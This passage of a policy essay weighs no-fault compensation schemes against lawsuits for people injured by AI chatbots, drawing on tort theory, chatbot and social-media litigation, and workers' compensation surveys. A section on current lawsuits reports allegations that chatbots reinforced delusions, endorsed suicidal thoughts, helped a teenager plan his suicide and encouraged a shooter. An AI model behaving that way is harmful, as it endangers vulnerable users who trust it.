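The fund also benefited from sympathy for the victims. Lawyers represented more than 1,400 families for free. Staff contacted every claimant and helped them find documents that would increase their payments. Feinberg travelled to England to explain the rules to foreign families, and persuaded undocumented workers' relatives that they could claim without risking deportation. He thinks only the nation's response to the attacks, which he compares to Pearl Harbor, can justify such a programme. AI injury claims would mostly arrive one at a time, from people the public had never heard of, and a claims office would have to keep treating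 them well for decades, whereas Feinberg's fund closed after 33 months.

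## What does a lawsuit provide that a payment does not?

A good compensation scheme could serve two purposes of tort law, paying injured people and making carelessness expensive. The scheme could pay Ellen within months, and a levy that rose with each company's record of injuries would give companies a reason to be careful. Several legal theorists think these two purposes leave out much of what a lawsuit is for. Their arguments differ, and they don't all count against the same kinds of scheme.

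### A public record of the wrong

The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz argues in *Treating Wrongs as Wrongs* (2017) that a court expresses a judgment about the defendant when it imposes tort liability, much as it does when it convicts a criminal. If Ellen wins, the court declares that the company wronged her. Hershovitz thinks victims need this declaration because it vindicates their standing with other people, who might otherwise conclude that the wrong didn't matter.

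On this view, the award can be tiny. In 2017 the singer Taylor Swift told a Denver jury that a radio host had groped her, asked for one dollar in damages, and won. The public understood the verdict even though a dollar was no real compensation.

The argument applies only to people whom someone wronged. A no-fault scheme also pays people whose injuries no reasonable company could have prevented. They lose little in this respect, because a court would have had no wrong to declare. But the scheme does not determine which claimants were wronged.

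### The power to make a company answer

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, American law professors, set out their civil recourse theory in *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020). They argue that because the law forbids victims to take revenge, it owes them a lawful way to act against the person who wronged them. A prosecutor decides whether to bring a criminal case, but Ellen decides whether to sue, and if she does, the company has to respond.

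On this theory, the power to sue matters whether or not the victim uses it. Ellen keeps that power under a scheme that leaves lawsuits open. If she signs a waiver, she gives it up by agreement, although the September 11 families whom Gillian Hadfield interviewed often felt they had little choice. An exclusive remedy removes the power from everyone in advance, including people who would never have sued, and on this theory a larger payment doesn't make up for that.

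Some plaintiffs say they want more than money from a lawsuit. In 1990 interviews cited by Heaton and colleagues, Tom Durkin found that asbestos plaintiffs repeatedly said they wanted a court to decide their case, quite apart from the money. They wanted to face the companies, present evidence of their injuries and hear an official finding. Tamara Relis later found that "It's not about the money!" was a common theme among medical malpractice plaintiffs. Their top aims were an admission of fault and preventing a repeat of the harm, and many also wanted an explanation. One plaintiff, whose mother had fallen in a hospital, said she sued only because she needed an apology. All of these people had chosen to sue, though, so their views may not be typical of injured people, and some may have played down money to avoid sounding greedy.

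### Rulings that apply to everyone else

Owen Fiss, a Yale law professor, made the best-known case for judgments over settlements in *Against Settlement* (1984). He argued that a judge's job is to interpret and enforce the values in public law as well as to resolve disputes. A settlement may bring the parties peace, but it leaves the public without a ruling. Fiss also pointed out that a poorer party who needs money at once may settle for less than the claim is worth.

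A ruling on Ellen's claim would give every developer some idea of what the law expects from a chatbot that answers medical questions, even though one stroke looks minor beside the civil rights cases Fiss often wrote about, such as school desegregation. According to The Argument, fear of lawsuits also gives AI companies a reason to agree on a standard of care before they release powerful models. A no-fault scheme needs no such standard, because it pays whether or not the company met one.

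Whether judges should set these standards is less clear. AI Frontiers argues that society is still working out what it expects of AI, so judges without much technical knowledge could shape the industry in ways nobody intended. That is a reasonable worry about early rulings, but appeal courts can correct a bad ruling and legislatures can override it. If an exclusive remedy kept questions about these standards out of court, they would stay open until a legislature took them up.

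### Documents

Discovery can uncover records that a company would never have volunteered, and these sometimes become public. Minnesota's 1998 settlement with the cigarette makers required them to open millions of pages of internal documents to the public. A lawsuit by British postmasters exposed faults in accounting software that the Post Office had long defended.

A compensation scheme's files could show that 400 people had been injured after taking the same chatbot's advice, which no single lawsuit would reveal. But they would not show that an engineer had asked for a warning and a manager had refused, which a lawsuit could uncover.

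The public sees discovery documents less often than the famous cases suggest. Judges commonly sign protective orders that bar the plaintiff's lawyers from sharing what the defendant hands over, and if the parties settle, the documents usually stay private. The result was different in Minnesota because the state itself was suing and made publication part of the settlement.

### What these arguments overlook

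Most lawsuits end before a court has declared that anyone did wrong. If Ellen settles confidentially, she gets no public finding, the court issues no ruling on the law, and the public sees no documents. By Hershovitz's or Fiss's standard, her settlement is little better than a payment from a scheme. Goldberg and Zipursky's argument holds up better, because Ellen's power to sue made the company negotiate with her.

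A lawsuit may have little effect on the company either. If the company has liability insurance, the insurer pays the claim up to the policy limit and usually controls the defence. The insurer can then settle because that is cheaper than a trial, whatever Ellen or the company's executives think the case is about. A levy on developers would spread the cost in a similar way. Any judgment would name the company, but a scheme could also publish the number of successful claims against each chatbot.

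A more serious difficulty is that few victims sue. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined New York hospital records from 1984, estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligent care filed a malpractice claim. If the figure for chatbots is similar, lawsuits would give a few victims recognition and leave the rest with neither recognition nor money. Ellen's power to make the company answer does her little good if no lawyer will take her case. Supporters of a compensation scheme could fairly argue that paying nearly all victims shows them more respect than relying on lawsuits that most of them never file.

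Money is also an unclear way to express blame. A jury's award mixes what the victim lost with what the jury thought of the defendant, and a judge or a legal cap may then change the total. Two plaintiffs sued after a student killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007. Heaton and colleagues recount that the jury found the state negligent and awarded $4 million, which the trial court cut to $100,000. The Virginia Supreme Court then overturned the verdict. One bereaved parent still took "a good measure of satisfaction" in the jury's decision, and didn't feel that the Supreme Court could take that away.

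This supports Hershovitz, since the verdict still mattered after all the money had gone. But the courts finally ruled that the state had no duty to warn students about the gunman. The lasting official finding against the university came from the US Department of Education, which fined it, without anyone having to sue, for failing to warn the campus after the first attack that day.

A court can also end a case without considering whether anyone did wrong. Some of the families affected by the Columbine High School shooting sued the principal and several teachers, claiming the staff knew the gunmen had violent tendencies. The court dismissed the suit because government immunity protected the staff.

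### The concert shooting

Heaton and colleagues' experiment about a shooting at a concert is the best available test of whether people who have received a payment still want to sue. Each respondent read one of five versions of a story in which a friend or relative was injured. They said whether they would advise that person to sue, chose whom to sue from a list, and explained their answers in their own words.

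| Medical bills and other economic losses | Paid by the fund | Left uncovered | Would recommend suing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | No fund | $5,000 | 85.2% |
| $55,000 | No fund | $55,000 | 89.7% |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 | 51.5% |
| $55,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 | 86.4% |
| $55,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | 62.7% |

About 300 people answered each version, so each figure has a margin of error of four to six percentage points.

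A fund that covered the whole loss reduced support for suing from 85% to about half. Paying $5,000 toward a $55,000 loss made almost no difference, as 86% still favoured suing. People seem to have judged the payment against the size of the loss. For an unpaid loss of $5,000, 85% recommended suing, but 63% did when $5,000 was all that remained of a larger loss. Ellen's $230,000 would cover about 96% of her bills and wages, so her case is closer to the versions in which the fund paid most or all of the loss.

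Even so, about half of respondents would have recommended suing over a loss that the fund had fully covered. Some of them may have been thinking of pain or fear, because the story listed only economic losses and didn't describe the injury.

Among people who favoured a lawsuit, payment from a fund had little effect on whom they wanted to sue. Overall, 79% would sue the gunman, 63% the security company, 50% the stadium's owner, 25% the promoter or performers, and 18% the gun's seller or manufacturer. Heaton and colleagues suggest that money from a fund may not change people's views of who was to blame. That is probably right, but the figures leave out everyone whom the payment persuaded not to sue. Some respondents also said they would sue parties they didn't blame in order to get enough money.

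Accountability was the main reason for suing. In every version, at least 60% of those who would sue cited accountability or retribution, while at least 25% said the compensation was inadequate. One respondent wrote, "Automatic payment does not punish the shooter. Hitting the pocket book does." Even after the fund had covered the whole loss, 51.5% of people recommended suing, so roughly three in ten (60% of 51.5%) would have recommended it for accountability.

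The reasons people gave also offer some support for compensation schemes. The share of would-be plaintiffs who complained about inadequate compensation was similar in every version. If payment had satisfied only people who wanted money, those complaints would have become rarer among the people who still wanted to sue. Payment therefore seems to have put off people who wanted accountability about as often as people who wanted money. Many of those who wanted accountability may have thought it was worth a lawsuit only if there was also money to win. Others thought it greedy to sue after a fund had paid.

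Black respondents were about ten percentage points more likely than white respondents to recommend suing, and Hispanic respondents about eight points more likely, after allowing for income and education. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. If it also holds for AI injuries, a scheme that barred lawsuits would take away something that some groups value more than others do.

Unlike an AI scheme that replaces lawsuits, the experiment's imagined fund required no waiver, so the answers don't show how people would react if taking the money meant giving up the lawsuit. Some would take it and consider the matter closed, and others might resent the condition more than they had wanted to sue. The fund's money also came from charities, companies and private donors, so participants had little reason to see it as an admission of responsibility.

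The story also had an obvious criminal. Heaton and colleagues think that a well-publicised prosecution might reduce the wish to sue in a real case. But after the convictions for the Oklahoma City bombing, some victims still wanted answers and sued Iraq, alleging that one of its agents had recruited the bombers. Nobody is likely to prosecute the company whose chatbot advised Ellen, so a lawsuit may be the only proceeding that could blame it. But people may also be less angry about bad medical advice than about a mass shooting, and the experiment doesn't show which difference matters more.

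People who can actually sue also behave differently from people imagining a lawsuit. The Virginia Tech fund paid each bereaved family $208,000 without asking for a waiver, and only two of about 200 potential claimants sued the university. Virginia's $100,000 cap on damages against the state probably discouraged many others. After Columbine, where a fund initially paid each bereaved family $50,000, there were 17 lawsuits. One family sued the gunmen's parents for $250 million and said they wanted to assign blame and prevent another shooting.

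The survey percentages are therefore better evidence of how many people think a lawsuit is justified after a fund has paid than of how many would go to court, which they predict poorly. Whether people think a lawsuit is justified is also more useful for assessing public trust, because that trust depends on the opinions of people who will mostly never have a claim.

### What AI lawsuits have achieved so far

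Families began suing chatbot companies only in 2024, and most of the cases against OpenAI are at an early stage, so the record is short. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 of the OpenAI cases under one judge, who would handle the questions they share, and paused them until that judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

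A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law and leave the families to rely on theories such as negligence. The families argue that it is a product, and that OpenAI made it defective by putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety. The answer would affect Ellen's case and probably most other chatbot injury claims, so it is the kind of ruling Fiss wanted courts to make. A no-fault scheme could pay claims without deciding the question.

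The AI LEAD Act, proposed in Congress, would apply product liability standards to AI developers and let injured people sue in federal court, according to National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

Elsewhere, judges have mostly ruled on whether cases can continue. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit while related cases went ahead in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The plaintiffs blame ChatGPT after a man killed his mother and then himself. In Florida, a woman is suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says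 ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The public has learned a lot from the complaints, but much of it didn't come from discovery. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleged that ChatGPT had helped him plan what it called a "beautiful suicide". Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, has described what the boy and the chatbot discussed in their last months of conversation. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the attorneys general who sued in October drew on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving its AI agents. A lawsuit can bring this kind of information to more people, but newspapers can do that too.

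One court has compelled OpenAI to hand over records. In April 2026 a woman sued the company, saying she was in immediate danger from a former boyfriend who would return to ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. The judge kept it blocked and ordered the company to give his chat logs to her lawyers by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order did not make the logs public. But this plaintiff was trying to prevent an injury, and a compensation scheme pays only after one has happened.

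Character.AI agreed in January to settle the suits against it on undisclosed terms and has since declared bankruptcy (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Google was also a defendant in those suits, but if a family sues only one company and that company goes bankrupt, the family may have to compete with other creditors for money. A fund that the whole industry paid into would not depend on one company's survival.

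Both companies also changed their products after families sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines filed their complaint, and Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. Regulators, legislators and reporters were pressing the companies too, so it is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed.

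The cases over social media and children's mental health are further along. They raise similar questions about whether a company designed something harmful, and they show how much the outcome depends on who is suing. *Google's YouTube settles case over social media harm to children* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that YouTube settled with a minor in June 2026, before trial, on confidential terms. The public therefore can't tell whether that plaintiff did well.

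A group of states that accused Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of designing its products to be addictive reached a much more open settlement with the company. A federal judge rejected most of Meta's attempt to end the case and sent it to trial in August before an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. On August 26, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). The company agreed to daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off, default blocks at night, muted notifications during school hours and new controls for parents, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

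That settlement is a partial answer to Fiss. It left the public without a verdict on whether Meta had broken the law, but it changed products that millions of teenagers use, and anyone can check whether the company keeps its promises. State officials could hold out for public terms because they didn't need the money to pay hospital bills.

| Lawsuits | What the public or the plaintiff got | Position in late 2026 |
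|---|---|---|
| Families against Character.AI and Google | Public complaints and a ruling that let one case proceed | Agreement to settle on undisclosed terms; Character.AI bankrupt |
| 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI | Public complaints | Pending |
| Alleged stalking victim against OpenAI | A blocked account, and chat logs for the plaintiff's lawyers | Early orders in April |
| Federal murder-suicide case against OpenAI | A ruling that it could continue alongside the state cases | Continuing as of April |
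| Nine states against OpenAI | Public complaints | Pending |
| Minor against YouTube | No public terms | Private settlement |
| States against Meta | A ruling that sent the case to trial, then published product changes | Public settlement |

The clearest change to a product came from the states' case, which a compensation scheme for private claims would not have barred. This weakens the argument that injured people must keep the right to sue so that someone can force companies to change. But in the chatbot cases, private plaintiffs sued first. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 and the Raines sued OpenAI in 2025. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the other eight states followed in October. If a compensation scheme had barred those families from suing, the attorneys general would have had fewer public allegations to build on and might have taken longer to act.

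## How do injured workers rate workers' compensation?

Most injured workers rate workers' compensation well, although some with contested claims say the process did them more damage than the injury. In the United States it is mostly an exclusive remedy, meaning that injured workers generally can't sue their employers, whereas the September 11 families could choose between the fund and a lawsuit. An AI scheme that barred Ellen from suing would be more like workers' compensation than the September 11 fund. In 2014, workers' compensation covered an estimated 132.7 million American workers and paid them $62.3 billion in benefits (Collie, Sheehan and colleagues, 2019, *Injured worker experiences of insurance claim processes and return to work*).

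### The bargain

Before the 1910s, an American worker who lost a hand in a factory could sue the employer for negligence, but usually got little or nothing. The employer could argue that the worker had been careless, that anyone who took the job had accepted its risks, or that a fellow employee had caused the accident. Employers won most cases with these defences, but occasionally faced a large verdict. In 1911, states began replacing these lawsuits with no-fault benefits. The Supreme Court upheld New York's law in 1917, and most states had a scheme by 1920. Mississippi was the last to adopt one, in 1948.

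Under the bargain, the employer's insurance pays for medical care and typically two-thirds of lost wages, up to a cap, no matter who caused the accident. In return, the worker gives up the right to sue the employer and receives no payment for pain. Texas still lets private employers opt out, but their workers can sue them for negligence, and the employers can't use the old defences.

One of the bargain's two main exceptions usually lets a worker sue an employer who caused the injury on purpose, though courts disagree about what counts as intentional. Many states require proof that the employer actually wanted to hurt someone, which almost no worker can show. New Jersey is less strict. In 2002 its Supreme Court let Rudolph Laidlow sue after a rolling mill caught his hand. His employer had wired the machine's safety guard out of the way and put it back only when government inspectors visited.

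Workers can also sue anyone other than their employer who helped cause the injury, such as the manufacturer of a defective machine. Many asbestos lawsuits came about this way. Insulation workers couldn't sue their employers, so they sued the companies that made the insulation. If a worker wins such a suit, the employer's insurer can usually reclaim what it has paid.

Suppose Ellen were a hospital nurse who was injured at work because of advice from an AI system the hospital had bought. American workers' compensation would stop her from suing the hospital, but not the AI company. An AI scheme that barred suits against developers would therefore take away more than workers' compensation does, because she could not sue the company that made the product.

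Canada's limits on lawsuits are broader. Lippel, in *Workers describe the effect of the workers' compensation process on their health*, explains that Québec protects every employer the scheme covers from being sued, with exceptions such as criminal negligence by a firm other than the worker's own. Other provinces bar suits against any insured employer, and even against doctors who give an injured worker poor medical care.

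### How no-fault claims become disputes

Removing fault from injury claims eliminates only one source of dispute. If a 50-year-old warehouse worker with a history of back trouble lifts a box and can't straighten up, his claim doesn't depend on whether his employer stacked the shelves too high. But the insurer may say that his back was already failing, its doctor may disagree with his, and his employer may offer him a desk job before he thinks he can sit for eight hours.

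Lippel interviewed 85 injured workers in Québec in 2003 and 2004, and describes how far such arguments can go. The province's compensation board has to accept the opinion of the worker's own doctor on most medical questions. But if the board or the employer disagrees, it can get a second opinion. If the worker's doctor doesn't change position, it can send both opinions to a third doctor, and either side can then appeal. The process can start again with each medical question, and one worker had been through 23 medical evaluations, none of them intended as treatment.

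Québec's appeal tribunal received 27,141 appeals in 2004–05, about 18 for every 100 of the 152,799 claims workers filed in 2004. However, one case can produce several appeals, and some appeals concerned older claims. Ontario's equivalent tribunal received 3,781 appeals in 2004.

Lippel blames much of the difference on experience rating, which bases an employer's premiums partly on the cost of its past claims and is meant to reward safe employers. In Québec, every dollar the board spent on a worker affected the premiums of medium and large firms, so they had a reason to contest the claim, the diagnosis and the length of the absence. Small firms that had pooled their risks had the same incentive.

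In Australia, formal dispute rates in 2015–16 ranged from 3.3% in Queensland to 31.3% in the small scheme for seafarers, according to Collie and colleagues. Informal disagreement is more widespread. The *2021 National Return To Work Survey Report* (2022), commissioned by Safe Work Australia, the federal workplace safety agency, found that 25.3% of claimants had had a difference of opinion with the organisation handling their claim. The figure was 33.7% among those paid for 40 or more days off work and 35.9% among those with mental illness claims. In New South Wales, a parliamentary committee has criticised insurers for an adversarial approach to claims, according to Mondaq's *Rebalancing workers compensation reform*.

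Some injured Australian workers who had accepted lighter or different duties said they had done so because they had no choice or felt pressured. This was true of about 10% of those with physical injuries and 22% of those with psychological injuries, according to Safe Work Australia's *National Return To Work Survey 2025 Analytical Report* (2025).

MacEachen, Kosny and colleagues (2010) begin *The 'toxic dose' of system problems* by noting that most people follow a fairly simple path through a claim and back to their jobs. They conducted 69 interviews to find out why some workers hadn't returned to work as expected.

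### Medical care, money and fairness

Surveys often ask about one of these and get quoted as if they had asked about all of them.

The best-known American interviews come from the Workers Compensation Research Institute (WCRI), a nonprofit whose members include insurers and employers. Its researchers telephone workers who have lost at least seven days of work, according to Safety National's *What Do Injured Workers Really Think About Workers’ Compensation?*. They measure recovery, return to work, recovery of earnings, access to medical care and satisfaction with that care, according to Risk & Insurance's *WCRI Surveyed Injured Workers from Four States; Here’s What It Found*, but they don't measure fairness.

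About one worker in six reported "big problems" getting the medical services they wanted, and a third of those said their employer or its insurer had discouraged them from seeing a provider or having a procedure. Another 14% of all the workers were very dissatisfied with their care overall. These figures come from *How workers fare under work comp varies greatly across states* (2016), a blog post about WCRI's results, which notes that some of the care people wanted may not have been necessary.

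Pennsylvania's results are more favorable. Researchers there analysed surveys of 27,212 injured workers over 14 years and found high satisfaction with medical care, according to LexisNexis' *Study reports high levels of satisfaction with healthcare*. But the state surveyed only workers who had been awarded benefits, as WorkCompCentral's *Is This Report on Worker Satisfaction Credible?* points out. Workers who were satisfied with their medical care may also have been unhappy with their insurer.

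Australia's national survey is more useful here because in 2021 it measured fairness separately from access to care. Interviewers surveyed 4,588 people with recent claims by phone, or 54.1% of the eligible people they reached. Of those interviewed, 86.2% said they could get the treatment they needed. Interviewers then read out 15 statements about fairness, using a scale that Renée-Louise Franche and colleagues had developed at an Ontario research institute in 2009. Four were about money, six about how the organisation made decisions, three about information, and two about whether its staff were polite and respectful. The scores below are averages from 1 to 5, and 3 is neutral.

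| | All claimants | Mental illness claims | Probable serious mental illness when interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| How decisions were made | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Information | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Personal treatment | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

On average, the Australian workers were mildly positive about everything they rated. They liked the staff best, as claimants on the September 11 fund did. But they rated the money slightly above the decision-making, while people paid by the September 11 fund were less satisfied with the amounts than with the procedures. That is probably because most of the workers needed a few weeks' wages, which they could check against a pay slip, and none were claiming for a relative's death. An AI scheme would receive claims for both lost wages and deaths.

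The last two columns are relevant to AI because many of the current lawsuits against chatbot companies allege psychological harm. Claimants with mental illness gave Australian workers' compensation some of its lowest scores. Their injuries are harder to prove, and other people are less inclined to believe them. In the 2025 survey, 64.5% of workers with psychological injuries felt that their supervisor thought they were faking or exaggerating, compared with 23.1% of those with physical injuries.

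In the scheme for Australian federal employees and some large national firms, 72% of workers in 2021 said the service had met or exceeded their expectations, according to Comcare's *Safe Work Australia’s national return to work survey project*. In the same survey, 35.4% of workers in the scheme reported a difference of opinion over their claim, and workers rated the scheme's decision-making slightly below the national average. A worker who expected very little could be satisfied with the service and still think the decision was unfair.

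Collie and colleagues studied 10,946 workers from earlier rounds of the survey, in 2013, 2014 and 2016. The workers had said whether they agreed with five statements, such as that the process was open and honest and that the system had treated them fairly. The researchers counted 77% as having had a positive experience, meaning that their average answer was above neutral. A worker could therefore count as positive while disagreeing that the system was fair or had helped with recovery. But agreement with the individual statements ranged from 72% to 82%, so the 77% figure is reasonable.

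Workers' experiences depended heavily on the type of injury. Of workers with fractures, 84.5% had a positive experience, compared with 53.3% of those with mental health conditions. Delay also mattered. Of workers whose claims went in within a week of the injury, 81.4% had a positive experience, compared with 63.5% of those whose claims took more than six months.

The 2025 survey found that 83.4% of workers could get the treatment they needed, a little lower than in 2021. But most people answered online in 2025, while everyone answered by phone in 2021, when some may have been more polite to an interviewer. Safe Work Australia's *National Return to Work Survey Key findings factsheet* (2025) also reports that 61.1% agreed their employer had treated them fairly during the claim. That isn't a rating of the scheme, since a worker might blame the employer but be grateful to the insurer.

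### Why interviews give a darker picture

Elizabeth Kilgour and colleagues reviewed 13 interview-based studies of how injured workers deal with insurers and found that most interactions were negative. Workers described disorganised systems, trouble getting treatment, and insurers who seemed to be manipulating their claims. *Wellbeing and the Lived Experience of Injured Workers*, which summarises the review, also says the system supports more than 80% of Australian claimants well and that they return to work without significant delay.

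Both can be true, because researchers who do long interviews usually look for people whose claims went wrong, as MacEachen and colleagues deliberately did. Lippel recruited through unions, law offices, clinics and newspaper advertisements, and warns that the 85 workers interviewed don't represent injured workers in general. Even among them, the board had at first accepted 79% of claims at least in part, but 61% of those still involved a dispute.

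The interviews are more useful for explaining what goes wrong than for estimating how often it does. More than half of Lippel's interviewees brought up stigma without being asked. One felt marked as an opportunist and said, "it's like you've got a label on your forehead". Some had learned that private detectives working for the board or the employer were filming them. One man hid at home for three years and made friends over short-wave radio because people there couldn't see him. Four women and thirteen men spoke of suicidal thoughts, although the interviewers never raised the subject.

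Injured workers also valued parts of the system. An accepted claim got people faster treatment than Canada's public health system offered, and one worker's surgery was moved up from November to August after a caseworker stepped in. Many spoke warmly of appeal hearings, even some who lost, if the person in charge listened to and believed them. Settling out of court didn't give them this satisfaction, which fits wider research on being heard and respected.

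### Stressful claims and slow recovery

If making a claim can damage people's health, that would be a reason not to replace lawsuits with a scheme, unless lawsuits do more damage. The most cited evidence is a 2014 study by the legal scholar Genevieve Grant and colleagues. *Stress After Filing Injury Claims Tied To Later Poorer Physical, Mental Health*, a news digest, reports that the study drew on about 1,000 Australians who had gone to hospital with injuries between 2004 and 2006. Of these, 332 had claimed compensation, not all of them for injuries at work.

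About a third of the claimants found it very stressful to work out what they needed to do. Around three in ten found delays very stressful, and roughly a quarter felt that way about the number of medical assessments, as did roughly a quarter about the amount they received. Six years after the injury, people who had found their claims stressful were more disabled, anxious and depressed than other claimants, and rated their quality of life lower.

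The stress of claiming may have made workers ill, but there are other possible explanations. In 2010, the researchers asked workers how stressful claiming had been and measured their health at about the same time. Someone who is depressed and in pain may remember the same claim as worse than someone who has recovered. People who cope badly with stress may also recover more slowly whatever the insurer does. When the researchers adjusted for this vulnerability, the links between stressful claims and poor health weakened, though most remained strong. A severe injury can also cause both a stressful claim and poor health, because it gives the insurer more to dispute and takes longer to heal.

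Studies that compare injured people who claim compensation with those who don't usually find that claimants recover less well. *Differences in perceived fairness and health outcomes in two injury compensation systems* gives the two main explanations. Claimants may have a financial reason not to get better while the claim is open, or the claims process may itself harm them, which researchers call secondary victimisation. It is also possible that people who are already worse off are more likely to claim. *Associations between compensable injury, perceived fault and pain and disability* notes that claimants often do worse even after accounting for the injury. But *The association between seeking financial compensation and injury recovery*, a study of people hurt in traffic, found that many of the differences were too small to matter much to patients.

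Collie and colleagues found that 84.3% of workers with a positive claims experience were working when interviewed, against 64.9% of the others. The gap remained after they adjusted for injury, age, health and other factors. However, they surveyed each person only once, so the link may partly reflect workers rating the insurer more favourably because they were back on full pay.

A scheme could settle much of this by giving a random half of its claimants a single caseworker and fewer forms, then comparing the two groups' health a few years later. Until one does, it is reasonable to think that a badly run claim makes some people's health worse, but not to estimate the size of the effect.

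### The people missing from the surveys

Australia's survey leaves out workers whose claims were rejected, according to Safe Work Australia's *National Return to Work Survey Data*. Including them would lower the 77%, but nobody knows by how much. In an AI scheme, where cause would often be hard to prove, rejected claimants could be a large share of the total and would probably be the angriest.

The surveys also have no comparison group of workers who could have sued their employers. A worker who rates the decision-making 3.6 out of 5 might have rated a lawsuit 2 or 4.5. Some studies compare no-fault claimants with people who had to prove fault, but most of them cover road accidents.

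None of the 15 fairness statements in the Australian survey concerns who was responsible for the injury, so a worker could agree with all of them and still believe that the employer had escaped responsibility for it. Lippel's study of injured workers is one of the few to address this. None of the workers said they wanted to sue their employer, although some people in Lippel's earlier study of Québec's no-fault car insurance had wanted to sue. But many of the workers were angry that the board treated the circumstances of the accident as irrelevant, particularly when the employer had been negligent or had broken safety rules.

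So people may stop wanting a lawsuit and still want someone to take the blame. Injured workers may also let the matter drop because they are used to the rules, since workers' compensation is older than anyone now filing a claim, or because they have to go on working for the employer. Neither reason would apply to Ellen, who doesn't work for the chatbot company and would know that other families had been suing it until the scheme began.

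The suspicion in these studies also falls mostly on the injured. When the employer's carelessness is no longer at issue, the main question left is whether the worker is telling the truth. In Australia's 2025 survey of 754 employers, 29.1% said that more investigation into whether claims were valid would help them get people back to work, and 49.7% said so when the injury was psychological. An AI compensation scheme could similarly make the public suspicious of claimants, with news stories about people who faked chatbot injuries and very few about the chatbots.

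### What happened to employers' accountability

Lippel describes a legal process in which no one blames the employer for the injury at any point in a claim, whatever the circumstances. The employer still bears some of the cost. Under the old law, a careless employer paid only when a worker sued and won, but under workers' compensation the employer or its insurer pays for nearly every accepted claim, and experience rating passes part of the cost back to the firm.

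Economists have found mixed evidence on whether workers' compensation made workplaces safer. James Chelius found that deaths from machinery fell after states adopted it in the early twentieth century, while Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose. Fishback argues that mine owners couldn't easily supervise men working alone underground, so paying for accidents was cheaper than preventing them. For more recent decades, Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that American job fatality rates would be more than a fifth higher without workers' compensation. The exact figures depend on assumptions about what would have happened under a different law, but these studies make it hard to argue that ending lawsuits must make companies careless.

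A firm can lower its premiums by preventing injuries or by fighting claims, and fighting claims may be cheaper. Lippel cites research from Québec suggesting that only very large firms respond to this incentive by hiring health and safety professionals, while others hire specialists in managing claims. A levy that rose with each AI developer's record of injuries would also tempt developers to fight claims.

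Since 1971 the United States has relied on a separate body, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), to judge whether employers broke safety rules. It inspects workplaces, issues citations and fines, and publishes the results. Some states, including California, run their own version. This part of the system most resembles a public finding of fault, and there is good evidence that it works. A 2012 *Science* study by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used California's practice of choosing some workplaces for inspection at random. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that could have been chosen but weren't. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs.

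Inspections can catch a hazard before it hurts anyone, which lawsuits rarely do. But inspectors visit only a small fraction of workplaces each year, and most injured workers never see one. The maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550 in 2025, much less than a jury might award for a lost hand. Workers can ask for an inspection, but they can't sue under the federal safety law if the agency does nothing. Marcus could receive all his compensation without anyone inspecting the shelves.

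A few states have made workers' compensation depend partly on fault again. In California, a worker injured because of the employer's serious and wilful misconduct can claim an extra 50% in compensation, and the employer can't insure against the increase. The worker has to prove the misconduct, which brings back much of the dispute over fault that workers' compensation was supposed to end.

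## Are no-fault schemes trusted more or less than courts?

Unlike surveys of injured workers, studies of birth injuries and road accidents compare people who claimed without proving fault with people who had to prove it. The results seem contradictory at first.

### Parents of injured babies

In the 1980s, malpractice insurance for American obstetricians became so expensive that some insurers stopped selling it. In response, Virginia in 1988 and Florida in 1989 set up no-fault funds for babies who suffer severe brain or spinal cord injuries during birth. Obstetricians who joined paid $5,000 a year, and hospitals paid $50 per delivery. Both funds covered care that no other source paid for. Only Florida's fund paid for pain and suffering, up to $100,000.

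The funds were nominally the exclusive remedy in nearly all cases, but Florida's courts let parents sue if nobody had told them before the birth that their doctor belonged to the fund, so many could choose between the fund and a lawsuit.

For *The Road from Medical Injury to Claims Resolution*, Sloan, Whetten-Goldstein and colleagues (1997) interviewed 122 mothers who had claimed from a fund, sued, or done both. For some comparisons they used an older survey of 127 Florida families who had sued over birth injuries that the fund did not cover.

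| | Claimed only from a fund (1996 survey) | Sued (1989–90 survey) |
|---|---|---|
| Would claim again | 82.3% | 95.1% |
| Found out what they wanted to know | 49.1% | 71.5% |
| Thought claiming made it harder to get health care for the child | 22.2% | 20.5% |

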